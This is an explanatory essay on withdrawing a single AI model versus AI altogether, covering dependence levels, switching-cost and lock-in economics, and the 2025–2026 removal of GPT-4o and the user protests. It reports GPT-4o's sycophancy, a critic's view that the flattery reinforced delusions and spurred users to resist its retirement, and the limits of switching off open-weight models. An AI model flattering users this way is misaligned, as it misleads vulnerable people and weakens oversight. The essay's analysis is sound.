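# Withdrawing one AI model and withdrawing reliance on AI altogether

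## What can be withdrawn when AI is withdrawn?

Withdrawing an AI system means ending or suspending access to a system that people already use, whoever makes the decision and whether or not the system continues to exist. AI companies do this routinely as they release new products, and in June 2026 a government order forced one of them to do it overnight. When OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in February 2026, users lost one model but still had a working chatbot. If a country banned all AI from its hospitals, the hospitals would have no other AI to use instead. People often use evidence about losing one model in arguments about losing AI altogether, so this section first sets out what a user can lose.

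### Four levels of dependence

A model is one trained AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, explains that developers make a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of connected nodes. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file of weights has, for practical purposes, the model. Most users reach the model only through an interface, either a product such as ChatGPT or an API, which lets other software send requests. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

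Take a clinic that drafts its letters to patients with AI. A doctor dictates some notes, the software turns them into a letter, and the doctor corrects and signs it. The clinic bought the software from a vendor, and the vendor's software sends the notes to a model that another company trained. This clinic relies on four things at once:

- the particular model that writes its letters;
- the interface or provider, meaning the vendor's product and the companies behind it;
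- the capability class, a kind of task that several models can do, in this case drafting clinical letters;
- the paradigm, the shared way of building all these models, at present large neural networks trained on very large amounts of data.

Each is a level of dependence, and the clinic can lose any of them. Its fallback is what it then uses instead: another model, an older tool, or people working unaided.

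| Level lost | What disappears | What remains | Likely fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model's way of writing letters, and the staff's feel for its usual mistakes | The vendor's software, the stored letters, all other models | Another model inside the same software |
| Interface or provider | The vendor's software and its link to the patient records | Rival products, and the model itself if another vendor offers it | A rival product |
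| Capability class | All AI drafting of clinical letters | AI for other tasks, such as transcribing dictation | Templates and staff |
| Paradigm | Every tool built on large neural networks, including transcription and translation | Software that programmers wrote rule by rule | Typists, interpreters, doctors at keyboards |

The tools in the paradigm row share a design. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the leading general-purpose models use one type of network, the transformer, which learns which parts of its input matter most for the task. The same design brought large gains in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. If the whole paradigm were withdrawn, a clinic might lose its dictation software as well as the software that writes its letters.

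Withdrawal at one level may or may not affect the others. The vendor can keep its product but replace the model inside it, without the clinic changing anything. The vendor can also go bankrupt while a competitor's product continues to use the same model. If the company that trained the model fails, the clinic loses that model and all the company's others, and so does every vendor that built on them.

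There is a bigger difference between losing a provider and losing a capability class. The clinic can replace a model or a vendor with other AI, but if it loses the whole class, it has to fall back on its staff. Whether they can still write forty letters a day depends on people and budgets, so we can't find out by comparing models.

### Acts that go by the name of withdrawal

A company can retire a model from an app and leave it running elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and that nothing would change in the API for the time being. A clinic whose vendor used the API would have noticed no difference. OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown date for two GPT-4o snapshots, which are versions of the model that do not change after release.

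Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the later version that ChatGPT users knew and were asking to have back. As *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out, that version had its own API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. When Wu wrote, OpenAI had not issued a fixed snapshot of it, and the newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dated from November 2024.

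The terms companies use for withdrawing a model do not reliably show who can still use it, or by what route. In its API documentation, OpenAI uses "deprecated" for a model whose end it has announced but which still works, and "shutdown" for one that no longer takes requests through the standard API. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, an OpenAI help page for ordinary users, instead describes GPT-4o as "deprecated in ChatGPT" on the day it became unavailable there. Even after a shutdown, some developers may be able to keep using a model by arranging dedicated capacity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company is keeping the model available to all paying subscribers of its chat product, and to API users on request.

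Suspension stops access to a model and leaves open whether access will return. Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. A suspension is awkward for the clinic because it doesn't know how long the suspension will last. Moving to another model takes money and testing, which are wasted if the old model comes back a week later.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour and keep its name. Wu recounts that OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model overly flattering. That September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Some API names are designed to change models, such as chat-latest, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with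 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. For the user, this is a partial withdrawal that is hard to notice. A fixed snapshot protects against changes to the model itself for as long as the provider keeps it running, but not against new filters placed around it.

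A legal recall is a withdrawal that an authority orders, though legal systems define it differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model", although the directive was an export control on access by foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

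Deletion means destroying the weights. Unlike the other acts, it makes a model impossible to bring back if no copy survives. It seems to be rare. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retirement almost never involves it. Cost is part of the reason. Storing the weights is cheap, while the cost of running models for the public grows, by Anthropic's account, roughly in line with the number of models served. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back if it chose to pay for it.

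All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on computers it controls. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can delete its copy, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but people who already downloaded the file can still run it on their own machines and upload it elsewhere. The developer cannot disable those copies or force a fix on them, so a business that built on the model keeps the model's flaws until it chooses to update. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once weights are out. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues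 knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

If the clinic runs a downloaded model on its own server, no vendor can take its letter writer away, but this also means that nobody outside the clinic can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A government could forbid the model's use, but a ban works only on people who obey it or whom the authorities can find.

### Dependence, attachment, preference and lock-in

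People who protest a withdrawal may be losing quite different things. Someone depends on AI if, without it, some of their work would go undone or be done much worse, even with the best fallback. For example, a clinic depends on AI drafting if its letters about test results would go out three weeks late without it.

Attachment is a bond with a particular system, so losing that system hurts even if a replacement does every task as well. A patient who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year, for example, may grieve its loss.

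Preference is weaker than either. A doctor who finds one model's letters warmer, and who works just as well with another, has a preference.

Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes leaving so difficult or expensive that people stay even when a better or safer option exists. The clinic is locked in if it distrusts its vendor but stays because three years of templates are in a format no competitor's software can read. Wu, reviewing research on online services, notes that when users cannot take their data with them, switching is harder and they have less bargaining power when prices or services change.

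One way to tell lock-in from dependence is to imagine that someone moves the clinic and its templates to the best alternative for free. The clinic ends up better off if it was merely locked in, but is still worse off if it depended on the old system.

In practice the four mix, and observers disagree about which one they are seeing. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied posts protesting against GPT-4o's first removal. The study separated "instrumental dependency", where people had built their work around the model, from "relational attachment", where they had bonded with it. About 6% of the posts expressed both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as a grief reaction driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement of lost capability. OpenAI reported that users preferred the model's style and warmth and wanted more time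 to move their work. The distinction matters because attachment is usually to one model and lock-in is often to a product or provider, while dependence can occur at any level. Grief over GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence about whether a clinic could manage without any AI.

### Switching off as a safety measure

The levels matter for safety because people often offer the reassurance that we can always switch off an AI system if it proves dangerous. That reassurance holds only if someone is able to switch the system off, doing so removes the danger, and the people who relied on the system can cope without it.

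A company can withdraw a single model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available.

The reassurance may be false for a capability class. Many companies in several countries would have to act together to withdraw it, and published copies would stay in circulation whatever the companies did. Users would have no other AI to turn to for the task. Bengio and colleagues list keeping humans involved, so that critical functions continue when AI systems fail, as one way a society can absorb such a shock. But they find little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

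Fault scope, the range of systems that share a fault, may also be one model, one provider's models, or every model of a paradigm. Switching off one model removes a fault that only that model has. Anthropic, an interested party, said its tests showed that several other models could find the same software vulnerabilities that had prompted the order against Fable 5. If that is right, the suspension took a product off the market but left the ability to find those vulnerabilities easily available.

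Safety requirements are the evidence and safeguards demanded before an AI system may be deployed at a given scale. These might include tests for dangerous abilities, filters on requests, or a release to a small group before everyone else. A regulator who counts on withdrawing a system later can accept less evidence at the start, but only if withdrawal will really be possible. Open-weight models are the clearest example of systems that can't be withdrawn. Bengio and colleagues report an open debate over whether some of these models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive exemptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* prioritizes testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm.

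The clinic's closed model is a less obvious case. Its provider can withdraw that one model in an afternoon, and the vendor can replace it. But a regulator considering AI letter writing across every clinic in the country may find no ready substitute for the service.

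## Why can each model be cheap to lose when AI as a whole is not?

A clinic that loses one AI model can switch to the next best one, so it loses only the difference in quality between the two, plus the trouble of switching. Losing every model that can write its letters may be many times worse, because its staff would then have to write them all.

### Working out the cost

Call the set of withdrawn systems S. It might contain one model, all of one provider's models, or every model that can draft a letter. The withdrawal cost of S is:

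C(S) = V(before) − V(left) + K

V(before) is the value of the clinic's best option before the withdrawal, and V(left) is the value of the best option that remains. Unaided work always counts as an option. K is the one-off cost of switching from one option to another.

Suppose the clinic can choose between models A, B and C, which are worth 100, 96 and 94 a month to it after fees and corrections. Unaided work is worth 60. These numbers, like the others in the clinic examples, are illustrative and do not come from measurements. With switching costs at zero for now, the monthly costs are:

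| Withdrawn | Best option left | Cost | Cost if unaided work is worth only 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| C | A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | C | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | Unaided work | 40 | 60 |

The losses from withdrawing each of the three models alone add up to 4, but withdrawing all three causes a loss of 40. The sum is too low because each single-model figure assumes that the other two models are still available. If the models are withdrawn one after another, withdrawing A causes a loss of 4, B adds 2, and C adds 34, even though withdrawing C causes no loss while A is still available.

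The last column covers deskilling, where staff get worse at writing letters because a machine has been writing them. If the value of their unaided work falls from 60 to 40, losing all three models reduces value by 60, but the loss from withdrawing any single model does not change. Someone who tracked only the single-model losses would not notice that the clinic had become more dependent on AI.

Progress in AI can have the same effect. If each model improves by 50, the loss from withdrawing A is still 4, while the loss from withdrawing all three is 90. More competition also makes each model easier to replace without making AI easier to give up. If a competitor releases a fourth model worth 99, the loss from withdrawing A is only 1, but the loss from withdrawing every model is the same as before.

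So a provider that retires a model and hears few complaints has learned about the first row of the table, but nobody can work out the last row from that. Conversely, a provider that defends its own model by listing everything AI does for clinics is claiming a loss of 40 when withdrawing that model would cause a loss of 4.

Switching costs can change which fallback is best. Suppose moving to B costs 5, because it needs new templates, while moving to C costs 1. If A is away for one month, C is cheaper, with a total cost of 7 against 9 for B. If A is away for a year, B is cheaper, with a total of 53 against 73 for C. During a suspension with no end date, the clinic can't tell which is cheaper.

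### What the simple version leaves out

The average loss can be small even when some users lose a lot. Suppose one user in 1,000 loses an extra 50 when A is withdrawn, perhaps a blind doctor whose screen reader works with only that model's software. This adds 0.05 to the average loss, but among a million users, 1,000 would each lose more than a typical user would if all AI disappeared. The average is a fair guide to the total loss, but a provider deciding who needs extra time or help has to look at individual cases.

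The calculation also assumes that everyone can move to the substitute at once. Running a model takes computing capacity, and the companies behind B and C may not have enough to spare. If 1,000 clinics lose A, but B has room for only 600 of them and C has room for none, then 600 clinics lose 4 each and 400 lose 40 each. The average loss is 18.4 until someone adds capacity. This problem is probably worse when a whole provider fails than when a provider retires one model, since a provider that retires a model can run its successor on the same computers.

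Finally, models can fail or be banned together. Suppose each of the three models has a 1% chance of being unavailable in a given month, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing all three at once is then one in a million, so a planner could reasonably ignore it. But suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a court order or a fault in a shared method removes all three. Multiplying the size of each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 0.04 a month for A alone and 0.2 for the shared event, five times as much. Such an event removes a whole capability class or paradigm, so having three models instead of one gives no protection.

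### What it costs to change sellers

Economists have studied K for decades, mostly for ordinary products. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a switching cost arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller, such as buying equipment, setting up an account or learning how a product works, and would have to repeat it for another. They focus on moves between firms, so their work applies mainly to the interface or provider level.

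Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned two products can go back to the first without learning it again, but incurs a transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, with every switch. A clinic that switches during a suspension and switches back afterwards therefore incurs transactional costs twice.

Switching costs also affect prices. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and cannot promise future prices. If serving the customer costs a firm 50 a year and switching costs the customer 8, the existing supplier can charge just under 58 in the second year, because switching to a rival that charges 50 would cost the customer 58 in total. Both firms expect this profit, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to 42.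 The customer pays 100 over the two years, the same as with no switching costs.

Customers usually fare worse in real markets. Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs more often raise prices than lower them, and make it hard for a new firm to enter on a large scale by winning over other firms' customers. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) says that most theoretical models support this view, but concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence. Sellers can also raise switching costs on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors could not sell blades to fit them.

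Existing estimates of switching costs vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate of 4.12% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers, and a range of 0 to 11% of the average balance for Finnish bank accounts. In a study of breakfast cereal, the implied cost of changing brands was $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Farrell and Klemperer warn that these studies treat customers as if they never think about the future. The estimates also cover only the cost of changing sellers. Having no bank loans at all would presumably cost a Norwegian borrower far more.

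Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that make products compatible, so that customers can move between them more easily. For AI, a shared format for templates would make it easier for a clinic to replace a vendor it had lost, but would not help a clinic that had lost every vendor.

### How a small lead becomes lock-in

So far, the value of each option has been fixed, but in practice it often depends on how many people have already chosen it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best.

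The model has two kinds of customer, who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each kind has a natural favourite, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every customer it gains. Suppose hospitals and small practices are choosing between two letter-writing products, A and B. To begin with, a hospital values A at 12 and B at 7, and a practice values A at 7 and B at 12. Every existing customer adds 2 to a product's value, because the vendor uses what it learns to improve the next version. Each newcomer takes the product that is worth more to it that day, and keeps it. Here is what three hospitals and three practices choose, depending on who comes first:

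| Order of arrival | Choices in turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals, then three practices | A, A, A, A, A, A | All six use A |
| Three practices, then three hospitals | B, B, B, B, B, B | All six use B |
| Hospital and practice by turns | A, B, A, B, A, B | Three use each |

In the first row, the fourth customer is a practice. It would get 12 from B, but A already has three customers and is worth 7 + 6 = 13 to it, so it takes A. Every later customer also takes A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary of the mathematics, describes such a threshold as a point of no return, which here is a lead of three customers. If customers keep arriving at random, with hospitals and practices equally likely, one product is certain to reach that lead eventually. Each product starts with a one in two chance of reaching it first, and a lead of one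 customer raises that chance to two in three.

Lock-in also becomes harder to undo over time. When A leads by three customers to none, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next practice to choose B, but when A leads by ten to none, the subsidy would have to exceed 15. In an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur observed that small subsidies cannot bring back a technology the market has excluded, but a large enough one can swing the whole market and drive out the former winner.

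Not every technology behaves like this. Arthur noted that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites are used first. He also noted that competitors can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. A popular AI model that runs short of computing capacity may be more like hydroelectric power.

Whether customers become locked in to one AI product or to a whole way of building AI depends on what improves with use. If customers' corrections improve only one vendor's product, customers become locked in to that product. If spending on any neural network pays for better chips and trains more engineers in the same methods, every vendor benefits. Customers can then move freely between vendors, while a different way of building AI falls further behind. Arthur's model applies to both cases, but it does not measure how strong either effect is.

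The best-known historical example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were already selling typewriters without typebars. Some used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

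Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and typists had a reason to learn the layout that most employers owned. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout. Employers had little incentive to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

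Offices were locked in to the keyboard layout, while Remington became easier to replace. An office could buy a different make of typewriter and keep its typists, because nearly every make now had the same keys. The clinic would be in a similar position if its staff learned to work with AI in a way that suits any model. That would make each model easier to replace, but it would also make it harder for the staff to stop working with AI.

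### How often lock-in does harm

David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout and gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that QWERTY was about as good a solution as its designers could have managed to the problem they faced in 1873, though that problem was temporary.

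Liebowitz and Margolis also made a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argue that early choices often have lasting effects, but that this does not make the result a mistake. Two options may have been equally good, or the chosen one may have turned out worse in a way that nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a correctable error only if people knew of a better option, could have taken it, and did not.

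Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare because someone can usually make money by preventing them. In an example of Arthur's, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B becomes the better choice once there are more than 50 adopters. Adopters who consider only their own immediate payoff all choose A. But if B has an owner, the owner can pay people to adopt it early and earn the money back later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such inducements, and A's owner only 1,450. Arthur's 1983 version assumed that nobody owned either technology or controlled its price.

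Video recorders support their case. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then RCA began selling rival VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to the blog post *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021). This evidence is weaker for skills that take people years to learn.

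Klemperer takes a middle position. Whether or not Dvorak is better, he writes, there was clearly a chance in the 1800s that someone would later invent a better keyboard, and it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. The market therefore never properly tested whether waiting was worth it. David himself wrote that his one story could not show how common such cases are.

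For AI, the objection is strongest at the level of products. A company that owns a better letter writer can offer clinics a cheap first year or pay for their move. The objection is weaker for a safer paradigm. Much of the benefit of safety would go to people who never buy the product, so the inventor could not charge for that benefit and would have less to spend on winning customers over. It is also unclear whether anyone has a safer paradigm that works as well as the present one. Until someone does, relying on neural networks is not an error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. But a clinic that has reorganised its work around AI would find it just as hard to give up, whether or not adopting it was a mistake.

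## What did the removal of GPT-4o show?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and users protested until the company brought it back. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, and that time the decision stood. Many of the protests were full of grief, but they are weak evidence of how badly people would cope without AI, because the protesters could still use other models and most ChatGPT users don't seem to have protested at all.

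### Two removals in six months

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. By Wu's count, it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days, so many of its users had never chosen it.

OpenAI first withdrew one version of GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, the company updated the model to improve how it saved memories and solved technical problems. It reversed the update on 29 April because the model had become overly agreeable, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. A sycophantic model might praise a reckless plan because the user seems to want praise. The reversal returned users to an earlier version they already knew.

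OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for everyone who logged in. Paying users could still choose a model from a menu, but OpenAI's launch notes listed only versions of GPT-5 on it. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast. According to Lai, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints within days and restored GPT-4o as a legacy option. This option was available only to paying users.

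Users who chose GPT-4o from the menu did not always get an answer from it. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router, software that decides which model replies, and said it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The dispute grew on 27 September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. On 3 October the router began sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI had just updated to recognise signs of distress. Users could find out which model was active by asking. People who confided in GPT-4o were probably the most likely to trigger the router, so they could pay for GPT-4o and still be switched to another model in the conversations that mattered most to them.

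On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It planned to remove GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5 the same day, but wrote that only GPT-4o deserved "special context". The company said that it had used the August feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, and that users could now adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. It removed GPT-4o on 13 February.

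Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer than ChatGPT's users. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down API access on 14 January 2027, and it recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. If that date holds, developers will have had some version of GPT-4o for eleven months longer.

### The 0.1% figure

OpenAI's main evidence that it could retire GPT-4o was that few people still used it. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be a lot of people, since 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

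The figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could no longer choose it. OpenAI did not say whether "users" included them. If it did, and if 5% of users paid for ChatGPT (an invented number), then 2% of the users who could choose GPT-4o would have chosen it, twenty times the published figure. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports a similar objection from a user on X, who said usage had fallen only because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall.

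A daily count also misses people. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every Sunday would appear in it only one day in seven, and someone who cancelled their subscription in August and moved to a competitor would not appear at all.

Few people chose GPT-4o, even though paying users only had to open a menu and free users who badly wanted it could have subscribed, if they could afford to. This suggests that, for most people, the gap in value between GPT-4o and the best remaining model was small. That gap is the main part of what users lose in a withdrawal when they don't have to pay much to switch. But the figure doesn't show how large the gap was for the people who kept choosing GPT-4o, whose loss is the one in dispute.

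### What the protesters wrote

The people who objected did so publicly, mostly on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai and Wu each collected posts with that hashtag. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, searched more broadly for posts about GPT-4o in the first two days after the August removal.

| Study | Posts | Period | Languages | Who classified them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | Japanese and English | The author and an AI model |
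| Lai | 1,482 from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | English | Two researchers |
| Wu | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts | 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 38 languages | An AI model, GPT-4o mini |

In Lai's sample, about 13% of posts described practical reliance on the model and about 27% described a bond with it, with 6.3% of posts in both groups. One person who ran a creative business had treated GPT-4o as a business partner and called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another user had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o he was no longer Rui. The business owner might accept a new model that did the work equally well, but no other model, however good, could be a substitute for the user who had named Rui.

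The 27% is a share of all posts under the hashtag, including slogans, and nearly 59% of those posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories. Of the 611 posts that did fit a category, about two thirds expressed attachment.

Naito found attachment more often, in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the two models performed. Naito attributes the difference between languages to culture, arguing that Japanese speakers are more likely to define themselves through relationships. The study did not test that explanation, and the gap could equally come from differences in who posts about AI on X in each language. The sample is small, and Naito settled the 27 cases where the human and AI classifications disagreed.

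Wu's much larger collection gives a more mixed picture. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The most common reason was trust and the continuity of a relationship, in 36.73% of those posts, followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies, in 30.60%. The lack of an equivalent appeared in 28.18%, and help with work, study or everyday tasks, together with the history of working with the model, in 11.35%. A post could count towards two reasons.

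Yet only 2.32% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as which model to switch to or how to switch. Wu concludes from these results that protesters doubted GPT-4o could be replaced at all, and so spent little time on how to replace it. A simpler explanation for the low number is that people who had found an alternative had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

The 28.18% figure is also better supported than the 2.32%. Wu had five AI models and one person label the same 200 sampled posts by the reasons they cited. The person agreed closely with the majority of the models on whether a post cited the lack of an equivalent, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not finished the same checks for post topics, the source of the 2.32%.

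Of the posts in Wu's collection that contained a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of the anger while still withdrawing the model.

Lai tried to find out what turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. A program scored each post from 0 to 3 for language about losing a choice, with 3 for coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". It separately flagged language about rights, consent and having a say. This rights language appeared in 14.9% of the 1,410 posts that scored 0 or 1, 14.6% of the 41 that scored 2, and 51.6% of the 31 that scored 3. Language of grief and betrayal did not increase sharply in the same way.

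If the pattern is real, a company that leaves people a choice would face fewer claims about rights, though perhaps just as much grief. But the 51.6% figure represents only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai calls the result suggestive. Since the sample contains about four posts per account, a few people could have written most of the 16. The result might also mean only that angry people use several kinds of strong language at once.

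All three samples include only people who chose to post, and the two larger ones include only people who used a protest hashtag. People also write for an audience, so a post may overstate what its author feels. Above all, none of the studies followed anyone afterwards to see whether they stopped using ChatGPT, moved to another model, or were content a month later.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

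Protesters often called GPT-5 cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison from March 2026, tested that complaint on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user seeks emotional support, for example after a bereavement or during panic attacks. Each model went through every conversation five times, giving ten replies each time, for a total of 2,100 across the three models. An automated tool scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

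| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice, including advice it should have left to a professional, and both differences were statistically significant. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes being in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

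The paper suggests that people missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more, so it sometimes produced a strikingly perceptive one, and people remember such replies better than average ones. This is a guess, since nobody showed the replies to users. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but it has no comparable following. The paper explains this by saying that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but makes the idea hard to test.

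The scores call for some caution. The paper's first author founded the company that owns the tool, and no human experts checked its ratings. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for differences. GPT-5-mini was also one of the smaller models of its generation, while OpenAI says most use had moved to GPT-5.2. The test accessed GPT-4o through the API, so it may not have used the version that people knew from ChatGPT.

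Even if the scores are right, users may have lost something real. A person may miss a model's humour or its long replies, and an empathy score may not capture either. The comparison does undermine the more specific claim that the newer models had stopped responding to people's feelings.

### Losing one model while others remain

The protesters mostly wanted a particular AI back. Everyone who lost GPT-4o could switch to its successor in ChatGPT the same afternoon, or to a competitor. The withdrawal probably affected most users little, but it was painful for some. The case is therefore good evidence of dependence concentrated on one model, mixed with a great deal of attachment.

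People grieved for GPT-4o, so their grief can't show how they would manage without any AI. The small number who kept choosing the model can't show this either, because most of those who stopped switched to GPT-5.2 and kept using AI.

A woman who talked to GPT-4o about her panic attacks most nights may have needed GPT-4o itself, or any chatbot that would listen. In February, OpenAI withdrew only GPT-4o. If she feels just as well supported by GPT-5.2 a month later, she depends on the capability class, emotional support in conversation, and losing the whole class could hurt her badly even though losing GPT-4o did not. If she is still worse off after a month, GPT-4o gave her something that its successor does not. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to follow people like her through the change, but so far they have only read posts.

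The closure of an entire companion app is slightly closer to the loss of AI altogether. Lai describes a study by Jaime Banks of users of Soulmate, an app that closed. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved as if someone had died. Lai thinks GPT-4o's users were less able to start again elsewhere because they saw their companion as part of that one model. But Soulmate's users could still turn to other AI services, so their experience doesn't show how people would cope if no AI could do the same job.

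### When attachment delays a withdrawal

The same events can also be read less sympathetically. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 but did not finally retire it until 13 February 2026, 190 days later. For nearly all of that time, paying users could still choose a model that some people considered unsafe. If a fairly small group can delay a model's retirement that long, "we can always switch it off" is less reassuring than it sounds, even for a single model on the company's own servers.

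People both inside and outside OpenAI criticised GPT-4o. Wu notes that in August 2025 the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning that its behaviour did not match what its developers should want, and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a similar argument from a critic who thought that training on people's ratings of its answers had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, which can look like care. He saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

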